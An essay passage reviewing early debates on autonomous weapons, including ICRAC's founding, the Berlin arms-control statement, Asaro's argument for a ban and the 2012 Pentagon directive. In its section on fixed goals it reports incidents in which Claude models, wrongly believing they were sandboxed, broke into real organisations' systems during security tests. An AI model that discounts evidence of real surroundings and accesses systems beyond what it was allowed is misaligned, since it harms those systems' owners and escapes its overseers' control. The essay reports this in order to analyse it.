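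Pakistan is probably the best real case. The United States carried out more than 400 drone strikes there between 2004 and 2018, and would probably not have sent pilots or commandos across the border that often. Sharkey cites Pakistani press reports that the early strikes killed 14 al-Qaeda leaders and perhaps more than 600 civilians, though he says nobody knows the true figures.

In 2011, the Obama administration told Congress that its operations in Libya, which included Predator strikes, were not "hostilities" that needed congressional approval under the War Powers Resolution. One reason it gave was that American forces were in little danger. Piloted aircraft also took part, so the low risk was not due to drones alone, but the case shows how a low risk of casualties can weaken a check on the decision to fight.

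Both cases involved limited attacks from the air, and the evidence about large wars is weaker. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 with well over 100,000 soldiers and no ground robots. Russia has continued its war in Ukraine despite enormous losses. Expected casualties don't deter every government from fighting, and they may matter less to one that can silence its critics.

Robots may also make it easier to avoid escalation. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran wargames with national security professionals, and the teams that lost a drone retaliated less than those that lost a piloted aircraft. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. This is some evidence against Sparrow's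 fear that drones on patrol near a rival's territory would lead to accidental war. It is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because a weapon that returned fire by itself would have given Trump no time to change his mind.

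## The first calls for arms control

The threshold argument is about what governments will do once they have robots, so engineers can't answer it by building better robots. Governments would have to accept limits, probably together because each would worry about the others, but in 2009 hardly anyone was asking them to do so.

### Two days in Sheffield

Altmann, Asaro, Sharkey and Sparrow had read each other's papers and found that they shared many worries about armed robots, especially autonomous ones. In September 2009 they founded ICRAC at a two-day meeting in Sheffield, which one of them joined electronically (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, *Armed military robots*, 2013). Altmann knew the most about arms control. He had done physics research for disarmament for 25 years, some of it on sensors that could check whether countries were keeping an agreement.

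In ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), which is less than 200 words long, the founders call for an urgent international discussion of arms control for military robots and list five things to consider. After the first UN meeting on autonomous weapons, Sharkey's *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* (2014) declared this part of the work done.

The founders listed the threshold of conflict first, though it is a reason for limits rather than a limit itself. They also proposed prohibiting the development, deployment and use of armed autonomous systems. In *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control*, an interview with Dabringer, Altmann (2010) gave two practical reasons for this prohibition: computers could not yet judge discrimination and proportionality, and autonomous weapons could start a war by accident.

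Two fleets of armed drones watching each other during a crisis could start a battle by accident. Whichever fired first could destroy much of the other, so both would have to react to the slightest sign of an attack, and a false alarm on one side could lead to real shooting by the other. Asaro later compared this to the stock market "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down by about 1,000 points. Share prices recovered most of that loss the same day, but a battle would be harder to undo.

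Remotely operated weapons were to stay legal, but with limits on their range, the weapons they could carry, and any deployment that threatens other states. The danger is surprise attack, including from the permanent patrols near a rival's airspace that Sparrow feared. A range limit would make it harder for a country to strike deep into another from its own territory, but would do less about drones based close to the target.

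The founders also wanted to keep nuclear weapons off unmanned systems. Altmann worried about treaties such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which barred the United States and Russia from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A country could build a nuclear-armed drone with such a range and say that it wasn't a missile. The treaty collapsed in 2019, mainly because of a Russian missile, but during the dispute Russia also argued that American armed drones violated it. Altmann had expected roughly this kind of dispute about definitions.

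The last proposal was to ban robot weapons in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from putting weapons of mass destruction in orbit but allows other weapons there. A satellite that can dock with another to repair it could also disable it, and a country that suddenly lost its early-warning satellites might think a nuclear attack had begun.

### The Berlin workshop

ICRAC held its first large meeting in Berlin from 20 to 22 September 2010, with money from the German Foundation for Peace Research and the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust. According to the German foundation's page on the workshop, *Arms Control for Robots*, the organisers meant to invite most of the scholars who had written on the subject, along with some military researchers and planners, the Red Cross, a few politicians or their staff, and a few campaigning organisations. ICRAC quotes the New York Times as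 reporting that human rights advocates and government officials attended.

The participants adopted a statement by majority vote, and 21 of them signed it. Ten of the signatories worked in Germany and the rest in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Australia. Nobody signed as a government official, and nobody came from an institution in Russia, China, Israel or South Korea. Some participants could not vote because of the institutions they worked for.

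Others disagreed with the statement's wording and its underlying ethics, policy and political strategy, according to a note published by ICRAC. The note didn't name them or explain their objections, so it is unclear whether they found the text too strict or too weak. Altmann, who helped draft the statement, would have preferred a ban on all new armed unmanned vehicles, including remotely operated ones.

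| Subject | Sheffield, 2009 (for discussion) | Berlin, 2010 (demands) |
|---|---|---|
| Armed autonomous robots | Prohibit development, deployment and use | Prohibit further development, acquisition, deployment and use, with possible exceptions |
| Remotely operated weapons | Limit range, weapons and threatening deployments | Limit range, payload, endurance and numbers |
| Nuclear weapons | Ban them on all unmanned systems | Ban them on new kinds of unmanned systems |
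| Space | Prohibit robot weapons | Prohibit robot weapons |
| Very small armed robots | No proposal | Restrict those below a minimum size |

The change to the nuclear proposal was sensible. Ballistic missiles are also uncrewed, so the Sheffield wording, read literally, would have required the nuclear powers to scrap nearly all their nuclear missiles.

The signatories considered it unacceptable for a machine to decide on the use of force, and wanted at least one person to be personally responsible for each such decision. They applied this to killing, injuring or incapacitating people, and to starting a fight between military units or a war. This would also make an autonomous robot with a stun gun illegal, so armies could not begin with non-lethal robots, as Lin and colleagues suggested they might.

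The signatories allowed exceptions where automation had "long been customary", or where it was needed to protect human life from an immediate threat. The Phalanx gun would qualify on both grounds, but South Korea could also claim the second exception for its sentry gun. The signatories left the exact definitions to treaty negotiators. They rejected in advance the argument that robots must be free to use force on their own to defend themselves or to beat other robots. They wrote that if the ban made robots worse at fighting each other, this would be welcome.

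Krishnan signed although he had doubted that states would accept a ban and thought that inspectors would have to look inside the robots' software to enforce one. Wallach and Allen also signed, but soon had similar doubts. According to Altmann and colleagues, by 2013 Wallach and Allen were suggesting that the US president begin with an executive order limiting when the country's weapons could initiate lethal force.

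### Limits before deployment

Preventive arms control means agreeing on limits before a weapon is in general use. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons are precedents, since they forbid states even to develop such weapons. Altmann judged a new military technology by whether it would weaken existing treaties and the laws of war, destabilize the military situation between rivals, or endanger people, society or the environment in peacetime. He thought armed robots did badly on all three.

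The main advantage of banning autonomous weapons early is political, because a country that has none only has to give up its plans, whereas one that has bought thousands has to scrap them, retrain its soldiers and disappoint its manufacturers. The disadvantage is that negotiators have to describe machines that don't exist yet.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, fits small robots poorly, although its negotiators foresaw unmanned vehicles and wrote definitions that apply with or without a crew. It defines a battle tank as weighing at least 16.5 tonnes and having a gun of at least 75 millimetres, so a country could build any number of smaller robot tanks. The definition of a combat aircraft has no minimum size, so an armed drone the size of a bird would count the same as a fighter jet. Altmann therefore proposed separate categories by weight, each with its own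 limit on numbers.

Inspectors could check such ceilings by visiting bases, counting and weighing the vehicles, and looking for bomb bays or attachment points under the wings. Very small robots would be much harder to find, which is one reason Altmann wanted to prohibit nearly all unmanned vehicles, even civilian ones, below a minimum size of 20 to 50 centimetres. This proposal looks dated now that shops sell drones of that size to hobbyists and many of the attack drones in Ukraine are not much bigger.

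A ban on autonomous attack is even harder to verify, because a software change might make a remotely operated drone autonomous. At the Berlin workshop, Asaro suggested a way to check compliance after an attack. Each armed robot would record its sensor data and its communications with the operator, and the army would have to hand over the records of any attack. Altmann wanted the Red Cross to examine them, since states were already used to its confidential visits to prisoners of war.

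This might work when the army cooperates. An army that had broken the rule could claim the records burned with the aircraft, or forge them. Even accurate records would show only that someone had pressed a button. An operator who approves thirty attacks a minute is hardly deciding on any of them, so the rule would probably also need to limit how many weapons one person controls.

Altmann also wanted remotely operated weapons to destroy themselves if they lost contact with the operator. This would stop them from operating without human control, but an enemy with a good radio jammer could destroy a whole fleet. Having them fly home would be safer for the army that owns them, but it would rely on the kind of automatic behaviour that worried ICRAC.

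### The fear of being handicapped

Lin and colleagues had already considered a ban in their 2008 report. They thought it would achieve little if only one country adopted it, "except to handicap that nation". They called the rush to develop autonomous robots "understandable and irresistible" because many countries were working on them. They also mentioned a possible defence of American research, which was that the United States would have more leverage to stop the weapons from spreading if it had them first.

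Altmann said that the important arms-producing states had to agree on mutual limits, with adequate means of checking them. ICRAC was not proposing that any country disarm alone. Lin and colleagues were close to this position. They pointed out that every nation believes it is doing the right thing, so America's opinion of itself could not settle who should have the weapons. They thought a solution would probably require new treaties and changes to the laws of war.

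The disagreement was mostly about when to negotiate. Altmann's view of export controls is a good reply to the argument that developing a weapon first gives a country leverage in negotiations. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of supplier states restricts exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The regime doesn't bind producers outside the group or limit how many its members build for themselves. A country that develops a weapon and then asks others not to have it is in much the same position as these suppliers. The United States had a near-monopoly on armed drones in 2010 and didn't use it to obtain a treaty. China, Turkey and Iran have since become major exporters.

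A more serious objection is that a treaty nobody can verify may handicap honest countries just as a unilateral ban would. Lin and colleagues noted that international bans on technology have been hard to enforce, although they were discussing a ban on robots that choose their own goals. If autonomy depends on software, a government could sign the treaty, keep the program ready and install it on the first day of a war. The limits on remotely operated weapons help because a country with only a few hundred short-range armed drones gains much less from cheating than one with fifty thousand. The ban on autonomy therefore makes more sense with the other Berlin demands than by itself.

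Others thought there was no hurry. Michael Codner of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, accepted that unpredictable robots would make it difficult to hold their users responsible. But he said that this was some way off and that ethics and law had time to cope (Fleming, 2009, *Campaign asks for international treaty to limit war robots*, New Scientist). Altmann thought that having this time was the best reason to start work on arms control.

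### "Fruitcake profs"

After the Berlin workshop, The Register's *Fruitcake profs demand strict curbs on killer robots* mocked the founders one by one. The article listed Sharkey's actors' union card among his credentials and introduced Asaro as the maker of a documentary about robot lovers. It said nobody serious had paid Sharkey any attention.

The article's one real argument was that if American drones stopped bombing Afghanistan and Pakistan, piloted bombers would do it instead and kill more people. That is possible, although the Berlin statement would have limited such drones, not abolished them. The Register makes fun of many people, so the article is weak evidence of what most readers thought. The Guardian and The New York Times covered the workshop soberly.

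Altmann said in 2010 that few governments had responded to ICRAC, though organisers of conferences, including military ones, regularly invited its members to speak. Most researchers in robotics and AI had not taken up the subject either. Ethik und Militär's *The need for a preemptive prohibition on fully autonomous weapons* (2014) describes the subject as largely unknown before the end of 2012, except to a fairly small community of soldiers, scientists, ethicists and lawyers.

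### Notice from the United Nations and the Red Cross

Official attention began shortly before the Berlin workshop. In August 2010 Philip Alston, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, sent the General Assembly his *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on Extrajudicial, Summary and Arbitrary Executions* (Alston, 2010), which included a long section on robots. He wrote that human rights organisations had hardly examined the subject. He found this understandable, since they were busy with floods and massacres, and robots seemed to belong in an Asimov novel.

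Alston asked the Secretary-General to bring together a group of soldiers, officials, lawyers, philosophers and engineers to advise on guidelines, but he did not call for a ban. The group was to consider whether unmanned weapons should be at least as safe as comparable manned ones, how armies should test them, and whether they should carry recorders so that investigators could find out what went wrong. It could also consider the "fundamental question" of whether lethal force should ever be fully automated.

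Alston's footnotes cite Arkin, Asaro, Sharkey, Sparrow, and Lin and colleagues, so the founding texts had reached the United Nations within three years. The University of Sheffield's *Shaping international policy and stimulating international public debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes Alston as later saying that Sharkey's work had been highly influential on the report. The university wrote the document to show the value of its research, but the footnotes suggest that the praise was deserved.

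Alston was well informed, but his report wrongly lists the Israeli Harpy, which attacks radars by itself, among weapons for which a person chooses the target and decides to fire. A better example of human control was Israel's line of machine guns on watchtowers along the border with Gaza, which a soldier in a command centre aimed and fired. Alston reported plans to remove the soldier from this system.

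The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took up the subject in 2011, a few years after its staff had told Singer that they had no time for robots. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014) dates its first concerns to a 2011 report that urged states to consider the legal, ethical and social issues. In September 2011 the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, told a conference in Sanremo that making an autonomous weapon apply the laws of war was a "monumental programming challenge" and might be impossible. He also accepted that a robot could be programmed to behave more ethically and much more cautiously than a human being, so his remarks were compatible with both Sharkey's views and Arkin's.

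Human Rights Watch approached ICRAC in February 2012, and the two organisations began to work together.

### Asaro's case for a ban

Altmann recognized that the legal argument for a ban could weaken as computers improved. He expected them to fall short of human judgment in war for another one or two decades, so his argument depended on a forecast that went no further than 2030. If robots one day consistently did better than people, he said, the laws of war might even require armies to replace their soldiers with them. He thought such capable machines would bring other dangers, perhaps to human existence, which might justify a ban anyway.

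In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, an article for the journal of the Red Cross, Asaro (2012) tried to find a case for a ban that would still hold if the technology improved. He was replying to people who thought a ban premature, unnecessary or even immoral, and he counted Arkin, Lin and the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman among them.

Asaro begins with the human right to life, which others may override only under limited conditions. Somebody has to establish in each case that those conditions hold. He argues that an automated process can't do this, because following a program is not the same as giving due consideration to whether a person should die. States and individuals therefore have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged the attack morally and legally legitimate. People have, in effect, a right not to be killed without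 human judgment. He says the laws of war already imply this requirement, but he wants it written explicitly into a treaty.

His definition of an autonomous weapon is broader than most, because the parts don't have to be in one machine. A drone could send pictures to a computer on another continent, which could then launch a missile from a third place. He would also apply the principle to police and border guards, and thinks similar arguments might cover automated decisions about arrest, deportation and eviction.

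Asaro's principle is attractive, and it fits the reluctance to let robots kill, even lawfully, that Moshkina and Arkin found in their survey. But it is unclear how specific the required judgment must be. Asaro requires it "in each and every case", but an officer who orders an artillery barrage does not consider each person it will kill. If judging the barrage as a whole to be legitimate is enough, then an officer who sends LOCAAS to find tanks, after checking that the area contains only enemy ones, seems to have done the same. If it is not enough, much of ordinary warfare would violate the principle. Asaro could answer that the officer knows where the shells will land, whereas LOCAAS selects the place itself. This is a real difference, though it may matter little in an empty desert.

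If Arkin turns out to be right, Asaro's principle would also lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose soldiers would kill ten civilians by mistake in a battle and robots only five. The principle would still require soldiers, and five more people, who also have a right to life, would die so that a human being could make the decisions. Asaro wanted to put research money into helping people make better decisions, which might narrow the gap, but if it didn't, it's hard to see why civilians should prefer his rule.

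## What the texts assumed and what they overlooked

Later critics accuse the early writers on military robots of focusing on the wrong questions. Dumouchel (2021), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that the debate has centred on who is responsible for a robot's killings and whether states should ban such machines, while existing weapons have been changing armies and politics. The criticism is partly fair, but the founding texts did mention several of the issues they supposedly overlooked, though one appears in just half a sentence about tiny aircraft.

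The table covers six of them. "Argued" means the author reasons about the subject for at least a paragraph, "mentioned" means the author raises it in passing or sets it aside, and "absent" means the author doesn't treat it as a question about armed robots. For Veruggio, only the roadmap's remarks on military robots count.

| Subject | Veruggio, 2006 | Sparrow, 2007 | Arkin, 2007 | Lin and colleagues, 2008 | Others who took it up |
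|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that recommends targets to people | Absent | Argued | Mentioned | Mentioned | Singer |
| Cheap drones and armed groups | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Singer, Krishnan |
| What the people under attack are owed | Mentioned | Argued | Argued, as safety | Argued | Sharkey, Asaro |
| Human dignity | Absent | Argued, as respect | Absent | Mentioned | Asaro, in 2012 |
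| Other countries' viewpoints | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Altmann |
| Influence of military funding | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Argued | Singer |

### The pilot and the moving icons

In 2007 Sparrow described research into a display for fighter pilots. A computer would interpret the readings from radar and other sensors and show each nearby object as a moving icon. The icon would indicate whether the object was probably friend or foe, how dangerous it was and where it was likely to go next. The pilot would have to act on this very quickly. Sparrow asked whether we could still hold the pilot responsible for shooting if the icon was wrong.

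In a note he raised the same worry about American missile defence, where a system might have to tell real warheads from dummies among dozens or hundreds of objects. He hoped that a human would control the launch of any counter-strike, but that person would still depend on the computer's information.

The question Sparrow left unanswered is also a problem for the rest of his paper. He says that human approval avoids his dilemma in the short to medium term. But if relying on a computer's account of the target is enough to bring the dilemma back, human approval may not avoid it even now.

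The pilot's blame depends partly on whether he or she had reason to doubt the icon and time to act on that doubt. A pilot who ignores a civilian radio signal is to blame for that, but one with four seconds and no other information mostly isn't. The question is then whether to blame whoever bought the display, knew its error rate and decided that four seconds was enough.

### Cheap drones and armed groups

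Lin and colleagues argue at length that rival states will copy American robots, perhaps after capturing one intact, but they say much less about anyone else. They report that Rear Admiral Chris Parry warned a London conference in 2008 that terrorists and criminals might use robots in attacks. When they survey aircraft not much larger than a hand, which then carried only cameras, they add that "the vehicle itself could be used in 'suicide' missions".

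That is a fair description of a weapon that both sides in Ukraine now use in huge numbers. But it doesn't reappear in their list of 24 issues, probably because they thought of armed robots as expensive machines.

The price also matters for the ethics, because the safeguards in these texts assume a buyer with lawyers, test ranges and a chain of command. In Dabringer's volume, he and Canning describe the legal review that an American weapon has to pass, which covers whether it can distinguish lawful targets and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. An armed group that straps a grenade to a hobby drone does no such review, and Arkin's governor wouldn't help either, since the group would have to choose to install it.

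### The people under attack, and dignity

The founding texts do discuss the people on the other side. Sparrow's argument rests on what an army owes to the enemies it kills and their relatives. Lin and colleagues worry that people in an occupied town will be less likely to trust an army whose robots patrol the streets and enforce the curfew, and that this distrust will make peace harder to reach afterwards.

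However, the texts often treat harm to prisoners and foreign civilians as a problem for the United States. They describe soldiers' crimes against these people as "unlawful actions that carry a significant political cost". Their evidence about attitudes also came mostly from soldiers, roboticists and survey respondents in rich countries, though Singer did interview Iraqi insurgents. American drones had been striking Pakistan since 2004, so by 2009 people there had lived under armed robots for years and could have been interviewed too.

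Lin and colleagues ask whether allowing robots to make ethical decisions might affront human dignity or cherished traditions, and whether it crosses a threshold that will inevitably lead to catastrophe. They answer that, without more detail, both worries appear to commit the "slippery slope" fallacy.

That answer fits only the second question. In a slippery slope argument, one step leads to worse ones, whereas someone who finds it degrading for a machine to decide to kill a person objects to the first step. The dismissal is surprising because Lin and colleagues had earlier explained Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, and credited it with introducing the idea of respect for persons. Sparrow drew on that idea. In *Robots and Respect*, he later concluded that the theoretical case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves was weaker than critics had sometimes claimed,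 though strong enough to support a ban. Dignity became prominent in later campaigns.

### Whose rules, and whose money

Lin and colleagues briefly consider the view that morality is relative to culture. They say that even if it were true, it wouldn't matter to their project, because American robots would follow the US military's own code. This is practical for a report to the US Navy, and they do concede elsewhere that every nation thinks of itself as moral, but the people an American robot might shoot haven't agreed to the American code.

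The codes also differ on important points. Germany has ratified Protocol I, the treaty under which a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, but the United States has not. An American robot and a German one could therefore have different instructions about the same person. In a joint operation, somebody would have to choose which instructions to follow, and the report gives no guidance on how to do so.

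Sparrow's paper describes other countries mainly as competitors that will want autonomous weapons as soon as one country has them. That may be a good forecast, but the paper leaves out what any of those countries thought about such weapons.

In his interview, Sparrow (2010) recalled that he came to the subject partly because he noticed, while writing about robot pets such as Sony's Aibo, how much robotics research the military paid for. "Killer Robots" cites a survey of leading robotics laboratories in which nearly all of those in Europe and the United States received military funding. Sparrow uses this to predict that artificial intelligence will end up in weapons, but he doesn't ask how military funding affects research on ethics.

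Lin and colleagues discuss whether armed forces might use ethicists as cover, which concerns what a sponsor does with the results. But a sponsor can have more influence earlier, by choosing the question. An army has an obvious use for research on how to make a robot obey the law but much less use for research on whether to buy the robot, so the second question could get too little attention even if every scholar did honest, good work.

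### One machine for one soldier

Sparrow imagines one aircraft, and Arkin designs a governor for one robot. Lin and colleagues picture one robot entering a building in place of one soldier. Coeckelbergh's *From Killer Machines to Doctrines and Swarms* (2011) objects to this focus on single killer machines. It also challenges the assumptions that military technology is only a means to an end and that the relevant developments are specifically "military".

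His point about means and ends is that a technology can change what its users aim at. Lin and colleagues describe something close to this in a footnote, though they use it only to show that policy can change unexpectedly. Sailors had long accepted a duty to rescue the crews of sinking ships. Submarines had little room for survivors and were vulnerable on the surface, so in 1942 the German navy released its submarines from the duty. Other navies soon did much the same, and the custom practically disappeared because submarine crews couldn't follow it, even when their vessels worked properly.

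Something similar could happen with surrender. If a robot can't take prisoners, an army might come to expect less of its forces when enemies try to surrender, and then judge the robot by that lower standard. Testing whether the robot follows the rules as well as a soldier wouldn't detect this change, because the rules themselves would have become looser.

The objection about single machines is also strong, but it overlooks some of what Lin and colleagues wrote. They describe each robot as doing the work of many soldiers, so they didn't believe in one-for-one replacement. They ask whether groups of robots should have a hierarchy or no central control, and who decides if the aircraft and the ground vehicles reach different results. They also cite the 2003 blackouts, in which a single fallen tree cut power to tens of millions of people in the United States and Canada, and fear that connected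 weapons could set off a chain of events too fast for anyone to stop.

The texts treated all this mainly as a source of errors, however, and applied moral reasoning only to the individual robot. Suppose that one drone photographs vehicles, a program on a distant computer matches them against a list, and another drone fires. The first drone and the program never use force, so an ethical governor installed in either would have nothing to block. The second drone has only the label it received. Each part can therefore pass its own test even when the system kills a family in a wrongly identified van.

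People are part of such networks too. Dumouchel points out that in a Predator crew the pilot pulls the trigger, but the sensor operator keeps the laser on the target while the missile falls, and an officer may have authorised the strike. He finds it hard to say who is to blame if they turn out to have hit a wedding. He also reports the opposite view, that drone crews leave no gap in responsibility because recordings show exactly what each person did. Both may be right, since a recording shows who did what but doesn't settle how to divide the blame, and a government can keep the recording secret.

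The need for remote crews also undermines the idea that robots replace people. Canning and Dabringer note that aircraft able to watch a place continuously may need more people to maintain and operate them, even though nobody is on board.

The use of hobby drones and general-purpose AI models in recent wars supports Coeckelbergh on the word "military". Much of the technology that makes modern weapons sophisticated comes from companies that sell mainly to civilians. But if everyone who improves a camera or a battery is helping to develop military robots, the idea gives little guidance on what any particular person should do, whereas the engineer who connects the camera to a warhead has a clear decision to make.

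### The frightened infantryman

The case for the better-than-human standard depends on which human the robot is compared with. Arkin's evidence came from soldiers and marines in Iraq. Lin and colleagues compare the robot with a soldier whose "adrenaline" is "running high". This comparison made sense for a robot that enters houses, and armies were planning such robots in 2008.

Frightened infantry were a poor comparison for aircraft even then. A Predator crew in Nevada isn't in danger and can watch a house for days. An autonomous drone would replace that crew, a piloted bomber or artillery, and sometimes the real alternative is not to attack. Whether the robot is an improvement depends on the comparison. Suppose that in every 100 attacks of a certain kind, frightened infantry hit the wrong people six times, a robot four times and a remote crew three times. The robot does better than the infantry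 but worse than the crew. If the army could safely wait a day and then hit the wrong people only once, waiting would be better than using either the robot or the crew.

Some writers made other comparisons. Sparrow compared smart weapons with artillery and cited others who thought smart weapons morally superior to unguided bombs. Lin and colleagues once compared a robot with its remote operator, whom they expected to have worse information. That argument is about information, so it needs different evidence from the argument about fear. A survey of angry soldiers in Iraq can't show whether software interprets a video feed better than a rested analyst.

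Comparing robots with infantrymen also draws attention to crimes of passion. Many wrongful deaths from air strikes have more ordinary causes, such as a bad map or an informant with a grudge, and in these cases a calm machine has no advantage over a calm officer with the same wrong information.

### Goals that stay fixed

Lin and colleagues answered Sparrow by proposing a slave morality for robots that learn. It divides a robot's program in two, so that the robot can revise its methods but never its goals. They call this a matter of correct programming.

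Nearly sixty pages earlier, the same report calls it "sorely outdated" to believe that robots do only what we have programmed them to do. The two passages are consistent if only the robot's methods are unpredictable, but that requires a clean boundary between the part that learns and the part that contains the goals.

Current AI models don't have such a boundary. Developers write instructions and rules for a model, but its tendency to follow them comes from training, as its other abilities do. Its goals aren't stored in a separate block of code that an engineer could lock.

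Recent evidence shows another weakness in the assumption. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had put them online. Anthropic's earlier *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

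The models didn't have to rewrite their goals to do this. They carried out their task of breaking into computers, but they were wrong about where they were and did little to check. Lin and colleagues worried about "rampancy", in which a machine overwrites its own purposes. Their two-part program would not have protected against a machine that keeps its purposes but misjudges its situation.

In a military version, officers might tell a robot that all civilians have left an area when some have stayed. The robot detects washing on a line and a child's bicycle, treats them as things left behind, and attacks the people it finds, without changing any of its rules. Arkin's design does somewhat better than the two-part program, because engineers could put a separate governor with fixed rules around a learning system. But the governor would also need information that civilians were still in the area.

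These incidents are limited evidence. The models were doing security exercises without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, and none controlled a weapon. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, although it had signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials, including Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

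Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

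Palantir's denial and the press account could both be largely true. Software can accurately display an old record that lists a building as military, and people can trust that record too much because it appears on a modern screen. So it isn't yet possible to say whether this was a failure of AI, intelligence work or command.

The case does raise Sparrow's question about the pilot. One team checking 1,000 targets one after another in 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each, and twenty teams dividing the work would have had about half an hour. Planners may also have prepared many targets long before the war, which would have given them more time but let the information become outdated. Whether the person who approved the strike is to blame depends on what they could have checked and on who set the pace.

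It also raises Sharkey's point that a decision to attack is only as good as the information behind it, and the question of how to divide responsibility among several careless people. Arkin's work is less obviously relevant. A rule against attacking schools is easy to write, and his governor could apply it every time, but only to buildings the database lists as schools.

Other questions from the founding texts hardly apply to this case. If Amodei's description is right, Maven was not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, because a person made the final decision. The case raises no questions about whether the machine wanted revenge or how to punish it. The reported mistake was about a building, so the case doesn't test whether a robot can tell a child from a fighter. A treaty requiring human approval of each attack would not have prevented the strike unless it also specified what the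 human had to check first.

### Foresight and hindsight

Writers in 2009 could hardly have guessed that phone parts would make small attack drones so cheap, or that armies would use models trained on enormous amounts of text, so it would be unfair to blame them for missing these developments. Their failed forecasts about robot armies were at least partly due to official plans.

The danger of old information was already visible in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The United States blamed outdated maps and databases that didn't show the embassy's new address. The shooting down of the Iranian airliner in 1988 and the Patriot accidents of 2003 had shown how people under pressure misread a computer's output or defer to it. An author writing in 2008 could have combined these cases and asked what happens when software produces targets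 faster but people check them no faster than before.

Sparrow had asked most of that question, and Singer had collected some of the cases. But the founding debate lacked a standard for how much a person must know, and how long they must have to think, before their approval of a target counts as a decision.

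## What later debate kept and what it changed

In November 2012 the debate moved from a few dozen scholars to campaigners and officials. On the 19th, Human Rights Watch and a legal clinic at Harvard published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. Two days later the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its rules on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) calls the directive the first policy on such weapons announced by any country. The campaigners based their case largely on the founding texts, none of which the officials cited.

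### *Losing Humanity*

Human Rights Watch combined arguments that different authors had made separately. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon couldn't reliably tell fighters from civilians or judge proportionality, that it would make wars easier to start, and that nobody could properly be held responsible for unlawful harm it caused.

Sharkey's influence is the best documented. The University of Sheffield lists 17 pages of *Losing Humanity* that cite him, and quotes the director of Human Rights Watch's arms division calling his work "hugely influential" in that report. The director was writing in support of the university, but anyone can check the page numbers.

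On accountability, Human Rights Watch cited Sparrow and used his method of asking in turn whether the commander, the programmer or the robot could be held responsible for a crime. It also considered the manufacturer. Sparrow worried about unfairness to the officer and disrespect for the dead, but Human Rights Watch had more practical reasons for concern. It wanted punishment to deter future crimes and give victims some satisfaction.

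*Losing Humanity* treats Arkin mainly as an opponent. Human Rights Watch examined his ethical governor and doubted that it could work. Arkin thought soldiers' emotions caused war crimes, but Human Rights Watch drew on Krishnan's point that people are naturally reluctant to kill and argued that emotions prevented them. Both are surely right about some soldiers, and neither had figures to show which effect is larger.

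Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in April 2013. In May, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, Christof Heyns, Alston's successor as the UN's expert on unlawful killings, presented his objections to the weapons and called for national moratoria. His report cites Sharkey too.

### Directive 3000.09

Scharre (2023) led the Pentagon working group that drafted the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Selecting a target means deciding which particular target, or specific group of targets, to attack. A weapon that a person watches and can stop still counts as autonomous if it doesn't need that person's input to attack.

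This definition leaves out everything that made "autonomous" hard to define in the founding texts, including learning, unpredictability and having ends of one's own. The table applies it to the five weapons that the founding authors classified so differently, though the directive names none of them.

| Weapon | Under the 2012 directive |
|---|---|
| Landmine | Outside the directive, which excludes mines |
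| Phalanx | Autonomous under human supervision; needs no special approval to defend a crewed ship or base |
| LOCAAS | Autonomous; needs special approval |
| Predator | Not autonomous, because its crew selects each target |
| South Korean sentry gun in automatic mode | Autonomous; would need special approval, because it selects people |

The directive settles the landmine problem by excluding mines. This is convenient because the office has other rules for them, but it doesn't explain the problem. The rest of the table improves on the older schemes because it no longer ranks the Phalanx below the Predator.

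Human Rights Watch also wrote of weapons that "select and engage" targets, so the two sides were arguing about roughly the same machines. That definition would cover Sparrow's aircraft, which bombs prisoners for reasons of its own, but also many much simpler weapons. Governments still haven't agreed on a definition for international use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

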